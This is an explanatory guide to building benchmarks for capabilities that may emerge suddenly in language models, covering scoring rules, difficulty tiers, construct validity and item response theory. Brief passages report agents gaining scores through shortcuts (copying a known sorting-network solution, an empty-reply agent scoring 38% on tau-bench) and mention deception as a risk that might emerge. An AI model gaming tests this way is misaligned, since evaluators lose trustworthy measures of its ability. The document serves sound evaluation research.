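# How to design a benchmark for a capability that may emerge suddenly: difficulty tiers and the choice between binary and partial-credit scoring

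## What emergent capabilities are and why scoring is in dispute

An emergent capability of large language models is an ability that smaller models lack and larger models have. A language model is a program that learns from a very large body of text to predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word). Developers have improved these models largely by increasing the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model), the amount of training text and the computation spent on training. As models are scaled up, their average error at predicting text falls along a smooth curve, which researchers have traced over more than seven orders of magnitude, as Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) note in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. Individual skills improve less steadily. On some tests, successively larger models did no better than guessing while training compute grew a hundredfold,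 and then the next model up could do the task.

Researchers still disagree about whether that suddenness comes from the models or from the tests. Anyone who builds a test for such an ability takes a side by choosing a scoring rule, even if they don't mean to.

### From one sum to a curve

A benchmark is a set of items, each a problem with a rule for scoring the answer. This rule, called the metric, turns an answer into a number. Suppose a model is asked to add 100 and 278, an example from Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?*, and answers 376 instead of 378.

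A binary score is 1 if the whole answer is right and 0 otherwise. The most common form is exact match, which compares the answer with the correct string of characters. If the correct answer is 378 and the model answers 376, it gets 0, the same as it would for −9.34. A partial-credit score can also take values in between. If each digit counts separately, the same answer of 376 gets two thirds, because the 3 and the 7 are right.

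A continuous score is computed from the probabilities the model gave to the possible answers rather than from the printed answer. Suppose the correct last digit is 8, and a model gives 8 a probability of 0.3 and 6 a probability of 0.5, so it prints 6. A larger model that gives 8 a probability of 0.45 and 6 a probability of 0.5 also prints 6. Exact match and the number of correct digits don't change, but a score based on the probability of the correct digit rises. The continuous score discussed most often in this debate is the Brier score, which averages the squared gap between the model's probabilities and the truth.

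Researchers give the same items to a series of models and plot each model's average score against its scale, usually on a logarithmic axis, where equal steps multiply scale by equal amounts. Scale is the quantity used to order the models, such as the number of parameters, the loss (the model's error at predicting text) at the end of pre-training, or the training compute, measured in FLOP (individual arithmetic operations). Different measures can change the models' order and spacing. DeepMind's Chinchilla has a quarter of the parameters of its sibling Gopher but took a similar amount of compute to train, so the two models are close together on a compute axis and far apart on a parameter axis. A jump is a rise in score between neighbouring models that is much larger than the changes before it.

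The curve also needs a baseline, the chance level, which is the score expected from guessing or from a simple strategy that does not use the capability. It is 50% for a two-option question, 25% for a four-option question and close to zero for a sum with a free-form answer. A model can score below chance because it does not answer in the required format. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, partly reset small models and retrained them on a mix of news text and four-option exam questions. Some of the retrained models never learned the format and scored near 0%, while others learned it and reached 25% or a little more. A rise from 0 to 25% on such a test looks impressive on a plot but need not involve any knowledge of the exam subjects.

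### The definition and its first cases

Most later work uses the definition from Wei and colleagues, who call an ability emergent when small models do not have it and larger ones do. They add that nobody could have predicted such an ability by extrapolating the smaller models' scores, and that performance typically stays near chance up to some threshold of scale, then rises well above chance. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023), the best-known critique of the idea, draws two properties from this account. Sharpness means that the ability goes from absent to present almost at once, and unpredictability means that it does so at a scale nobody foresaw.

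The two properties are separate from the one-sentence definition, which doesn't specify how quickly an ability must appear. An ability that improved gradually from nothing over ten successive models would meet that definition. So "candidate emergent capability" is the safer term for an ability that seems absent in weaker models and present in stronger ones, until somebody has checked whether the change is sudden.

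Wei and colleagues collected many cases, 137 according to *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025). Three of them show both the pattern and its weak points.

The most famous example is arithmetic. On a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication from BIG-Bench, a crowd-sourced collection of more than 200 tasks, OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero over several orders of magnitude of compute. Wei and colleagues put the jump in scores at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, with the 13-billion-parameter model. Google's LaMDA made a similar jump at about 10^23 FLOP and 68 billion parameters. Berti and colleagues cite earlier figures for three-digit addition alone, in which accuracy was 1% at 6 billion parameters, 8% at 13 billion and 80% at 175 billion. In those figures, most of the rise comes after the threshold Wei and colleagues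 give. No GPT-3 model falls between 13 and 175 billion parameters, a gap of about thirteenfold in compute, so the plot would look the same whether accuracy jumped somewhere in that gap or climbed steadily across it.

Word in Context tests whether a model can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences, so guessing scores 50%. When shown one worked example, GPT-3 and Chinchilla did no better than chance, even at their largest sizes, which were trained with around 5 × 10^23 FLOP. GPT-3's developers suggested that the architecture or the training objective might be at fault, and proposed a different design. Google's PaLM, with 540 billion parameters and 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, later scored above chance without that redesign, which showed that the earlier failures were a limit of the models tried rather than of the method. However, the evidence for a sharp change on this test comes from a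 single model, and the next smaller PaLM model used roughly a tenth of the compute.

MMLU, the third case, is a set of four-option exam questions in 57 subjects, from law to mathematics. Models trained with about 10^22 FLOP or less did no better than guessing on average, but those trained with 3 to 5 × 10^23 FLOP did much better. Wei and Tay (2022) write in *Characterizing Emergent Phenomena in Large Language Models*, a plain-language summary of the same cases, that no model improved smoothly on any of the three tasks.

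The models in these cases date from 2022 or earlier, and the thresholds describe particular model families under the training methods of the time. The figure of 2 × 10^22 FLOP for addition, for example, is not a general compute requirement. Wei and colleagues acknowledged this limit. They counted 14 BIG-Bench tasks on which a PaLM model with 62 billion parameters beat chance while GPT-3 with 175 billion and LaMDA with 137 billion did not, although the PaLM model had used less compute. Better training data is one likely reason.

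### Where a jump can come from

Researchers agree that the large models could do sums that the small ones mostly got wrong, but they disagree about why the improvement looked sudden. The model itself may change abruptly. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, followed small models through training and found that the probability of the correct next token stayed very low, then rose sharply between two neighbouring checkpoints (saved copies of the model), so the jump did not come from applying a pass mark. Schaeffer and colleagues argue instead that the score is usually responsible, because a rule such as exact match can make smooth progress look abrupt. The mix of questions can also make progress look sudden. Wu and Lo (2024), in *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*,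 sorted questions by difficulty and found that, below the threshold, scores on easy and hard questions moved in opposite directions and roughly cancelled out, so the average stayed flat until both began to rise. The sample may also be too small. A model that gets one sum in a hundred right will score zero on a 50-item test about three times in five, and will look as though it cannot add.

These explanations are compatible, and all of them may contribute to a single curve. The objection about scoring is now part of the standard account. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), for example, presents it directly after the definition by Wei and colleagues. But *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of models, concludes that the choice of metric explains only some reported jumps, since researchers have also seen sharp changes in continuous scores and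 inside models during single training runs. Experiments by Zhao and colleagues complicate both views. Models of the same size that differed only in training seed, the random starting point of a run, split into a group that had the skill and a group that did not. A curve with one model at each size can therefore show a jump, or fail to show one, by chance.

Researchers also disagree about what is worth measuring. According to Quanta Magazine, Jason Wei replied to the critics that for an ability like arithmetic, only the right answer matters. That seems correct for practical uses of arithmetic, where a partly correct sum is no help. But Schaeffer and colleagues asked a different question, whether anyone could have predicted the right answers.

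### Why advance warning matters

The unexpected appearance of an ordinary ability is an inconvenience. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that safety researchers are more concerned because, if abilities arrive suddenly, a larger model might acquire a dangerous one without warning. Wei and colleagues mention inadvertent deception and the synthesis of harmful content among the risks that might emerge this way.

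The right precautions depend on whether a dangerous ability grows predictably or can appear suddenly. If it grows predictably, a developer can track it, decide in advance the level at which safeguards must be ready, and prepare them before the ability reaches that level. If the ability can be absent in one model and well developed in the next, larger one, a low score on the first is poor evidence about the second. Developers then need to have safeguards in place before the larger model exists and to test at many points during training, because a low score at one checkpoint offers little assurance about the finished model.

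A sudden jump can still be a problem even if it comes from the score. Tianshi Li, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, told Quanta Magazine that the critique by Schaeffer and colleagues does not explain how to predict which metrics will show an abrupt improvement, or when. Many harms also depend on complete success. An attack plan that fails at its last step may do little damage, so a binary score may reflect the danger most closely, even where its jump is an artefact of scoring. The critique's practical value is that a different score on the same answers might have given warning of the jump.

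How far in advance emergence can be predicted is an open question. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes one of the more promising methods, from Snell and colleagues in 2024. Fine-tuning, which is extra training on the task, brings out an ability in weaker models than would otherwise show it. The researchers measured how far the point of emergence moved with the amount of extra training, and used this to predict from small models whether the ability would appear in models with up to four times the compute. That range is much smaller than the thirteenfold gap between the two largest GPT-3 models. The survey also reports that researchers found nearly all the known early-warning signs inside models by looking back over finished training runs.

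According to Computer Weekly's *Second ever international AI safety report published*, the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an evidence review that grew out of the 2023 summit of world leaders at Bletchley Park, describes the arrival of new capabilities as "often difficult to predict, even for developers". It also warns that benchmark results alone cannot reliably predict real-world risk.

### What a benchmark can settle

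A well-built benchmark can show that one model outscores a neighbouring model by more than sampling error would explain, on its items and under its prompts. It can also show whether the difference remains under a different scoring method or among items of similar difficulty. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on deep learning theory, lists four checks that strengthen a claim of emergence, which cover the metric, the slice of items, the prompt, and the mechanism inside the model. A benchmark can provide the first three.

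Berti and colleagues, drawing on work by Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, argue that an abrupt performance curve is neither necessary nor sufficient for emergence in the physicists' sense. On their view, the most convincing evidence is a compact mechanism inside the model that explains the new behaviour. This is a demanding standard, and most of the 137 catalogued abilities remain untested against it. A well-studied case, small networks that learn modular arithmetic, shows why scores cannot replace such evidence. In modular arithmetic, numbers wrap round like the hours on a clock. The networks' accuracy on new problems can sit near chance for a long stretch of training and then rise sharply. *Understanding AI from the Inside* recounts that the jump was real, but researchers who took these networks apart found that the mechanism for the correct method had been growing gradually throughout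 the flat stretch.

A benchmark builder therefore doesn't need to settle what emergence is. The builder first defines the ability and writes down what would count as a jump, because it is too easy to find a definition that fits a curve one has already seen. The next step is to write easy, medium and hard items, so that weak models can get some right and strong models still get some wrong. The builder then chooses the score, which depends on what a partly right answer to those items is worth. After that, the builder can test the resulting curve with more items, other scores and, where the budget allows, more than one training run at each model size.

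## Defining the capability and saying in advance what would count as a jump

"Can do arithmetic" is too vague a name to test. In Wei and colleagues' catalogue, GPT-3 needed 175 billion parameters to add and subtract four- or five-digit numbers, far more than it needed for three-digit ones. Yet LaMDA models with 40 million parameters did better at eight-digit addition once researchers had fine-tuned them to write out the intermediate steps. The GPT-3 result took about 3,500 times as much training compute. The claim that arithmetic emerges at some scale therefore has no definite meaning unless it specifies which problems the model has to solve and what help it gets.

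### A definition in five parts

A usable definition states what the model receives, what it must produce, what help it may use, which cases the test covers, and what isn't enough to pass. The table compares a bad definition with a good one.

| | Bad definition | Good definition |
|---|---|---|
| Name | Can do arithmetic | Can add long whole numbers without tools |
| Input | Arithmetic questions | Two whole numbers of equal length, from three to eight digits, written in figures in one English sentence |
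| Required output | The right answer | The sum in figures, without commas, alone on the last line |
| Allowed help | Not stated | Two worked examples and up to 500 tokens of written working; no calculator, code or search |
| Range of cases | Not stated | Random pairs of each length, all with at least two carries |
| What must not suffice | Not stated | Recalling sums, adding each column without carrying, or getting only the format right |

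Two benchmark builders could both follow the bad definition and disagree about whether the same model has the capability. One might ask for 7 + 5 and allow a calculator, while the other might ask for the product of two eight-digit numbers and allow no tools.

"Can plan" also needs a precise definition. Under one possible definition, a model can plan if, given eight errands with opening hours and travel times, it finds an order that meets every constraint without running code. The builder generates the lists so that two simple strategies, doing the errands in the order given and doing them in order of closing time, always fail.

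Ruling out such strategies takes the most thought. In the addition test, a large model could answer short sums from memory, because there are only 810,000 ordered pairs of three-digit numbers and it may have seen many of them in training. Six-digit numbers give about 8 × 10^11 pairs, far too many to memorise. Requiring at least two carries in every sum rules out another shortcut, which is to add each column separately and never carry. A model that does this would get every such sum wrong, but it would get about 30% of random three-digit sums right, because 55 of the 100 pairs of digits add up to 9 or less and only the units and tens columns have to avoid a carry (0.55 × 0.55 ≈ 0.30).

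Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026) write in *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* that a score supports a claim about a capability only if success on the test requires that capability. They examined 2,385 records of agents (models that act through tools such as a browser or a command line) on 15 benchmarks. One task called for an efficient sorting network, a fixed sequence of comparisons that puts numbers in order. The best solution was already public, and the agent received full marks for writing it out, with no sign of having run a search of its own.

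An agent can also score points by doing nothing. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes this problem in τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents. In 38% of the airline tasks, the request is impossible, such as changing a non-refundable ticket. The correct outcome is an unchanged booking, so an agent that returned empty replies scored 38%, higher than the 35% scored by an agent built on GPT-4o. Running an empty-reply agent before any real model will reveal this kind of fault in an afternoon.

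Shortcuts are particularly damaging in a test for emergence. If only the strongest model can find the shortcut, its score jumps even though the ability the benchmark is named for has not changed.

### Construct validity

A benchmark has construct validity if its score measures the ability it is named after. The term comes from psychology, where researchers have to measure traits, such as personality, that they cannot observe directly. Correlations with other tests are part of the usual evidence. A valid test of addition should rank models much as other addition tests do, and its rankings should agree less closely with those from tests of unrelated skills.

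With language models, the second half of that pattern is hard to obtain because bigger models tend to be better at nearly everything. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, found that the main "capability" researchers extract from benchmark scores with psychologists' statistical methods is often a stand-in for model size. An addition test and a history test will therefore correlate across any series of growing models. The correlation is more informative when the models are of similar size.

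For *Measuring what Matters* (2025), Bean, Kearns and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 benchmark papers from six leading conferences. Of these papers, 78.2% defined what they set out to measure, but the reviewers judged 47.8% of the definitions contested, so about two papers in five had a widely accepted definition. Just over half of all the papers (53.4%) gave any evidence of construct validity. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, so in most of the rest a reader cannot tell whether a gap between two models exceeds noise. Exact match was the only scoring method in 40.7% of the papers, and partial credit was the only method in 0.9%. Schaeffer and colleagues blame exact match for many apparent jumps.

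These shares are approximate. Two reviewers read the same paper in only 46 cases, and their agreement was 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The sample also excludes benchmarks that companies publish without peer review.

Zhu and colleagues distinguish two kinds of validity in agent benchmarks. Task validity means that a model can solve the task if and only if it has the capability, and outcome validity means that the scorer reports success if and only if the task succeeded. They applied a checklist to ten benchmarks and found task validity faults in seven, outcome validity faults in seven, and reporting gaps in all ten. They chose the ten for popularity and coverage, so the counts do not estimate how common such faults are in general. Some faults lowered scores. In OSWorld, a test of computer use, 13 of the 46 Chrome tasks had stopped working because the websites had changed.

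*Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger audit, in which a language model inspected 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks and reported a major fault in 25.7% of them. Mathematics had the lowest rate, 13.2%, and 65% of its major faults were in the instructions, typically because the prompt did not specify which answer the scorer would accept. Such a prompt lacks the "required output" part of the definition. The overall rate is uncertain because the model makes mistakes. On one set of command-line tasks, 58% of its findings closely matched faults that the maintainers had fixed independently, though the maintainers' list was incomplete.

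### Testing the component skills

Adding two eight-digit numbers involves several smaller skills, and a jump in any one of them can look like a jump in addition. Bean and colleagues found that 61.2% of the benchmarks they reviewed measured such composite abilities, and they advise testing the parts separately.

For addition, the builder can ask the model to copy an eight-digit number, to add two single digits with and without a carried 1, and to mark which columns of a sum produce a carry. The single-digit test has only 200 cases, so the builder can run them all. If the models just below the jump do well on every part but still fail the sums, the new ability lies in combining the parts. If the copying score also leaps between the models just below and just above the jump, the benchmark has measured a jump in copying.

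Answering in the required format is also a component, and the easiest to overlook. The builder can test it by giving the model the answer and asking it only to write the answer in that format. Suppose two neighbouring models both work out half the sums correctly, but one follows the format 40% of the time and the other 98%. If format errors are unrelated to the difficulty of the sum, the models will score 20% and 49%, which looks like a jump even though they are equally good at addition.

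Scoring only the answers that follow the format can also mislead, because a weak model may keep to the format mainly on easy sums. It is safer to report both figures and let the model retry a malformed answer. Sometimes the builder can remove an unwanted component altogether. GSM8K, a set of school word problems, is meant to test reasoning but also requires correct calculation. Bean and colleagues suggest accepting the answer as an expression, such as 12 × 4 + 7, and having the scoring program calculate the result.

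### Choosing the scale

Whether a curve shows a jump depends on which models are neighbours and how far apart they are. The choice of scale decides both.

| Scale | Available for closed models in 2026? | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | Mostly not | Ignores the amount of training; overstates models that use only some of their parameters at a time |
| Training compute | Mostly not | Treats efficient and wasteful training as equal, so families are not comparable |
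| Pre-training loss | Mostly not | Comparable only on the same text, divided into tokens in the same way |
| General capability index | Yes, for widely tested models | May include the ability under test; rises when many skills rise together |
| Release date | Yes | Mixes model size with changes in training methods and commercial timing |

Plotting scores against training compute avoids the misleading gap between Chinchilla and Gopher that appears when plotting them against parameter count, but compute works best within one model family. Across families, it can make a jump look gradual. GPT-3's arithmetic scores jumped at a lower level of compute than LaMDA's, so a single curve fitted to both would rise gradually between the two thresholds. Pre-training loss partly corrects for differences in training efficiency, and on one account of emergence, an ability appears at a given loss regardless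 of model size. However, outsiders can rarely obtain this loss for a closed model.

Wide spacing between models, like the gap between the two largest GPT-3 models, can create a jump on any scale. If an ability climbs smoothly from 5% to 95% as compute grows tenfold, and each model has ten times the compute of the one before, almost the whole climb can fall between two consecutive models. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, argue that many reported jumps come from series with about five models. They placed 77 open models from 21 families on a common scale derived from their scores on standard benchmarks. On that scale, four tasks from the original catalogue of emergent abilities, including three-digit subtraction, followed smooth S-shaped curves. Curves fitted to the weaker models on this scale also predicted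 the stronger models' performance better than training compute did.

This kind of scale needs no information from the developer, so it is the most practical choice for closed models. The best-known example is the Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research organisation Epoch AI. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes the method, which estimates each model's ability and each benchmark's difficulty together, so models can be placed on one scale even if they took different tests. *Frontier Lag* (2026) reports that the index is fixed at 130 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 for GPT-5, and that it draws on coding, mathematics, agentic tasks, knowledge and writing.

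Kearns's objection that such measures stand in for size matters less here. It is a serious fault in a measure presented as a reasoning score, but the horizontal axis needs roughly that kind of stand-in. Circularity is a bigger problem, because if the index contains arithmetic tests, a leap in arithmetic also moves the model to the right, and the curve looks smoother than it should. Ruan and colleagues had a related reason for leaving GSM8K out of their scale when they predicted arithmetic, which was that including it would have made the task too easy. And if a new training method improves every skill at once, the index rises with the test score and the jump disappears. A jump on an index therefore means that one ability improved much faster than the others.

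Different indices may also space the same models differently. *Messier* (2026), which builds a capability scale from public test results, reports a rank correlation of 0.84 with Epoch's index over 74 models. The two scales largely agree on the order of the models, but the gaps between models may still differ, and whether a plot shows a jump depends on those gaps. A benchmark builder who relies on an index should repeat the plot with a second index.

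Compute is the natural main scale for a series of open models from one family. For closed models, the main scale is a capability index that excludes the benchmarks closest to the ability being tested, with release date as a rough check.

### Fixing the statement before any model runs

A builder who looks at the results before defining a jump has many chances to find one. Ten models give nine gaps between neighbours, so scoring them under four rules gives 36 comparisons. If each had a 5% chance of a false alarm, the builder should expect about two jumps from noise alone.

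Preregistration, or depositing a dated plan before collecting data, is the standard protection. It works less well with language models, because anyone can test a released model before writing the plan. In *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026) propose settling the procedure on existing models, registering it, and then running it on the first eligible model released afterwards. They tested this on studies that use language models to label data. Of the seven set-ups that had produced a false finding on the previous model, six failed to reproduce it on the next. The method also suits the study of emergence, since people often expect the jump in the next model. But it adds only one point, at the top of the curve, and cannot show what happened lower down.

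The plan should specify how the test will be run and scored, as well as the predicted results. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) locked its predictions, pass marks, exact prompts and scoring scripts in one file, and its software stopped if a provider returned a different model version from the one named. The researchers did not edit the file afterwards, even to correct a flaw. Departures from a plan are acceptable if readers can see them. *IatroBench* (2026), a benchmark of what models leave out of clinical answers, includes a table comparing each registered analysis with the one the researchers ran. It discloses that they scored empty answers they had planned to exclude, and that one of the six models would have missed the significance threshold under the original rule.

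The hardest entry to write is how large a rise must be to count as a jump. Size alone is not enough, because a smooth curve can also produce a large rise. If each model has twice the compute of the one before, the earlier example of a smooth climb from 5% to 95% over a tenfold range can rise by as much as 42 points between neighbouring models. But whenever a rise on that curve reaches 40 points, the previous rise is at least 17, so the larger is never more than about 2.4 times the smaller. A rule that requires a rise of at least 40 points and at least four times the previous rise excludes this curve, with some room for sampling error. With 400 items, that error is at most about 7 points either way on the difference between two models. A steeper smooth curve would still pass, and only models closer together in compute could show that it is smooth.

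The rule should also apply to sums of a single length, because if each length has its own threshold, an average over all lengths will climb gradually and hide the jumps. A completed statement for the addition test could read as follows.

| Entry | What the builder commits to |
|---|---|
| Claim | The ability to add six-digit numbers without tools appears suddenly in this series |
| Models | Ten open models from one family, listed by exact version, each with about twice the training compute of the one before; one training run at each size |
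| Scale | Training compute, on a logarithmic axis |
| Items | 400 new six-digit sums for the main result and 100 of each other length; prompts and scoring program deposited with this statement |
| Score | Share of sums with every digit right; malformed answers count as wrong after one retry; format test reported alongside |
| Jump | A rise of at least 40 points between neighbouring models, at least four times the largest earlier rise, with at least two earlier rises for comparison |
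| Refuted if | Scores go from below 10% to above 80% across the series and no rise meets that rule |
| Undecided if | No rise meets the rule and the scores do not span that range, or the format score rises by 20 points or more at the same place as the jump |

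## Building easy, medium and hard items

The plan for the addition test assumes that longer sums are harder. That is fairly safe, because each extra digit adds one more step of the same kind, but in most tasks the builder has to find out what makes an item hard. If all the items are too hard for the weaker models, those models score zero, and the first model to solve any of them seems to have gained the ability suddenly. A single average over easy and hard items can also hide changes, as Wu and Lo found when they sorted questions by difficulty. Grouping items into tiers of similar difficulty helps with both problems, but only if the difficulty labels are right.

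A builder can assign difficulty based on the settings of the program that generates the items, evidence of how hard people find them, or the results of other models. These methods fail in different ways, so it helps to check one against another.

### Difficulty from generator settings

A generator is a program that writes items according to chosen settings, such as the number of steps, objects to keep track of, and distractors (irrelevant details). *Agentick* (Berseth, 2026) uses generators to build 37 small grid-world tasks, such as mazes and key-and-door puzzles, at four difficulty levels. Each step up in level changes several settings together, including grid size, number of objects and task length. The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded.

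| Agent | Easy | Medium | Hard | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | .494 | .332 | .223 | .189 |
| PPO (learns by trial and error from images) | .606 | .277 | .160 | .104 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | .445 | .259 | .110 | .098 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, fine-tuned on worked solutions | .647 | .467 | .369 | .303 |
| Mean | .548 | .334 | .215 | .173 |

Every agent's success rate falls at each step up in difficulty, so the settings do control difficulty on average, but the steps are uneven. The mean falls by 21 points from easy to medium but by only 4 from hard to expert. For the plain Qwen model, the last drop is 1.2 points, too small to distinguish from chance with 925 attempts at each level. Success rates also vary widely between tasks at the same level. At the hard level, three commercial models never succeeded at five of the reasoning tasks, while all three succeeded at a tool-use task at least 96% of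 the time. A builder who wants the tasks within a tier to be similarly difficult therefore has to tune each one separately.

For some tasks, an obvious setting such as puzzle size has little to do with difficulty. In *NOLLI*, Choi, Park and colleagues (2026) built 15 types of puzzle and adjusted each generator until a reference model solved the easy, medium and hard items at set rates. In 7 of the 15 types, the hard puzzles were no larger than the easy ones. In Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto marked squares, a small grid with many boxes can be harder than a large grid with few (*Frontier Learning*, 2026). *ArgGYM* (2026), a benchmark of reasoning about arguments that other arguments can defeat, warns that its level numbers describe a curriculum and do not guarantee rising difficulty.

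A higher difficulty setting can even make an item easier. In a task from *Automating Benchmark Design* (Dsouza, Vishwakarma and colleagues, 2025), the model has to find a sequence of operations that turns one number into another. Addition, subtraction, multiplication and division each combine the current number with itself, so subtraction always gives 0. If the generator produces a ten-step sequence that ends in subtraction, the target is 0 and a single subtraction solves the item. The task missed its difficulty target by the most at the hard level, which Dsouza and colleagues attribute to degenerate solutions.

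### Difficulty from human evidence

Human evidence of an item's difficulty includes how long people take on it, how experts rate it, and what share of people solve it. FrontierMath, Epoch AI's collection of mostly unpublished mathematics problems, relies on expert judgement. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, the first three tiers range from undergraduate problems to problems suited to an advanced graduate student, and Tier 4 is research-level mathematics.

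This ordering has held only roughly for models. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025) pooled 127 model runs on the first three tiers and found that models had solved more of the lower tiers. But *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* points out that one early reasoning model, o3-mini-high, solved 28% of Tier 3, barely below the average. In June 2026, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had scored 87% on Tiers 1–3 and 88% on Tier 4. The tier that experts considered hardest was no harder for this model than the rest, although scores this high are weak evidence about the order of difficulty.

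The mismatch arises partly because people and models find different things hard. Most mathematicians may fail to solve a problem because it depends on an obscure result, which a model may have read or can look up. In Epoch AI's pooled runs, the only system with web search solved 14 problems that no other system had solved. The time a person takes has a similar weakness as a measure of difficulty, because it also depends on the amount of work. Sorting a thousand names takes a person much longer than solving a short riddle, but a model may find the riddle harder.

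Pass rates also depend on who took the test. A problem that 40% of entrants solve at an elite tournament is harder than one that 40% solve in a school contest. *Easy2Hard-Bench*, by Ding, Deng and colleagues, accounts for this by jointly estimating the difficulty of problems and the skill of the people attempting them. For chess puzzles and programming problems, it treats each attempt as a game between the person and the problem, and rates both with a system designed for chess players. A problem gets a high rating when strong players fail to solve it.

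Expert ratings have an advantage over all of these statistics because they can be final before any model has run. For *EsoLang-Bench* (2026), a test of programming in deliberately odd languages, the researchers outlined a solution to every problem and assigned its tier from the complexity and number of steps. They published the outlines, so readers can repeat the tier assignment. But the researchers acknowledge that the outlines don't capture all of a problem's difficulty, since adding two integers takes one symbol in Python and a long series of operations on a memory tape in a language called Brainfuck.

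### Difficulty from model results

The third method is to run existing models and see what they can solve. Dsouza and colleagues automated this with a "designer" model that proposes settings for an item generator. The generator writes a small batch of items, and a target model, OpenAI's o4-mini, attempts them. The designer then uses the success rate to propose better settings. After ten rounds, the program keeps the settings whose success rate came closest to the goal, which was .90 for the trivial tier, .75 for easy, .50 for medium and .25 for hard.

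With GPT-5 as the designer, the average miss was 5.3 points on a spatial reasoning task, 9.0 on the arithmetic task and 13.2 on airline customer service. When the tiers are 25 points apart, an easy tier that came out 13 points too hard and a medium tier that came out 13 points too easy would have about the same success rate.

Choi and colleagues used the same three targets with Google's Gemini 3 Flash, and required each tier to land within 10 points of its target on 100 items. All 51 tiers that they tuned directly met this requirement. Because they stopped tuning as soon as a batch fit, the fit could be partly due to luck, so they checked some of the settings on newly generated items. Of the 24 tiers they checked, 20 stayed within their bands and the other four missed them by at most 7 points.

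Using models to select individual items is riskier. *Evaluating Interactive Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) cut more than 2,000 candidate games to 474 by filtering for difficulty with trial runs of three leading models, then checking that the rules were clear and the games solvable. Such filtering is common and often sensible, but in a test for emergence it can create an apparent jump in ability. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of solving each item on any attempt, and the builder keeps only the items it failed on one attempt. Its recorded score on those items is zero, but it would score about 30% if it tried again. A new model of the same ability would also score about 30%, and would seem to have improved from zero. The builder can avoid this by tuning the generator's settings instead of selecting items, and by leaving the models used for tuning out of the final comparison.

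### Item response theory

Item response theory turns a table of right and wrong answers into estimates of how hard each item is and how able each model is. Its commonest form for this purpose, which *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) traces to work on human test-takers by Lord in 1952 and Birnbaum in 1968, has two parameters for each item:

P = 1/(1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

P is the probability that a given model solves a given item. The model's ability, θ (theta), and the item's difficulty, b, are on the same scale, and when they are equal, the model has a 50% chance of solving the item. The item's discrimination, a, is how steeply that chance rises as ability passes b.

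Suppose three models with abilities of 0, 1 and 2 attempt a six-digit sum with difficulty b = 1 and discrimination a = 2. For the weakest model, the exponent is −2 × (0 − 1) = 2, so its chance of answering correctly is P = 1/(1 + e²), or 12%. The middle model has a 50% chance and the strongest 88%. If the same sum had a = 6, the three chances would be 0.2%, 50% and 99.8%.

Highly discriminating items separate models with few questions, but each one is close to a step function of ability. If a builder selects the items that best separate last year's models from this year's, the average score will rise steeply between them, even if a fair sample of items would show a gradual climb. Discrimination is therefore a poor basis for choosing items for a test of suddenness. It is still useful for deciding which items to recheck, especially when it is near zero or negative, since an arithmetic problem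 that strong models miss more often than weak ones probably has the wrong answer in its key.

Multiple-choice items need an extra term for guessing. Ding and colleagues use P = c + (1 − c)/(1 + exp(−(θ − b))), where c is the chance level and every item has the same discrimination. With four options, c is 0.25, and a language model whose ability θ is three units below an item's difficulty b has a 29% chance of answering correctly. They fitted their statistical models to competition results and, for three existing benchmarks, to the answers of thousands of language models on a public leaderboard.

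The theory also measures how much an item reveals about a model. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) gives this as a²P(1 − P), which is greatest when the model has an even chance of answering correctly (P = 0.5). At P = 0.95, an item provides about a fifth as much information. Fluid Benchmarking uses this measure to give each model its own test. As Ai2's *Fluid language model benchmarking* describes, it starts with an item of average difficulty, updates its estimate of the model's ability after each answer, and then picks the most informative remaining item. On MMLU, it used a fiftieth as many items as standard testing and gave more valid, less noisy results. It also reduced the share of mislabelled items that models met by 99%.

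These savings depend on item difficulties that researchers estimated from earlier models, and a new ability can change those difficulties. An eight-digit sum is much harder than a six-digit one for a model that cannot carry reliably, but may be almost as easy for a model that has mastered carrying. Researchers also cannot estimate the difficulty of an item that no model has solved. They can say only that it is either broken or too hard for every model tested. And because the formula assumes a smooth curve, a plot of scores against the fitted θ will tend to look smooth. For a candidate emergent capability, it is safer to give every model the same items, use the theory to place the tiers, and plot scores against a variable that does not depend on the test.

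### More of the same skill

Most importantly, tiers should vary how much of one skill an item requires, without adding a new skill. Eight-digit sums, for example, require more carrying than three-digit sums but no new operation. If the hard tier also requires another skill, its curve may show when models acquired that other skill.

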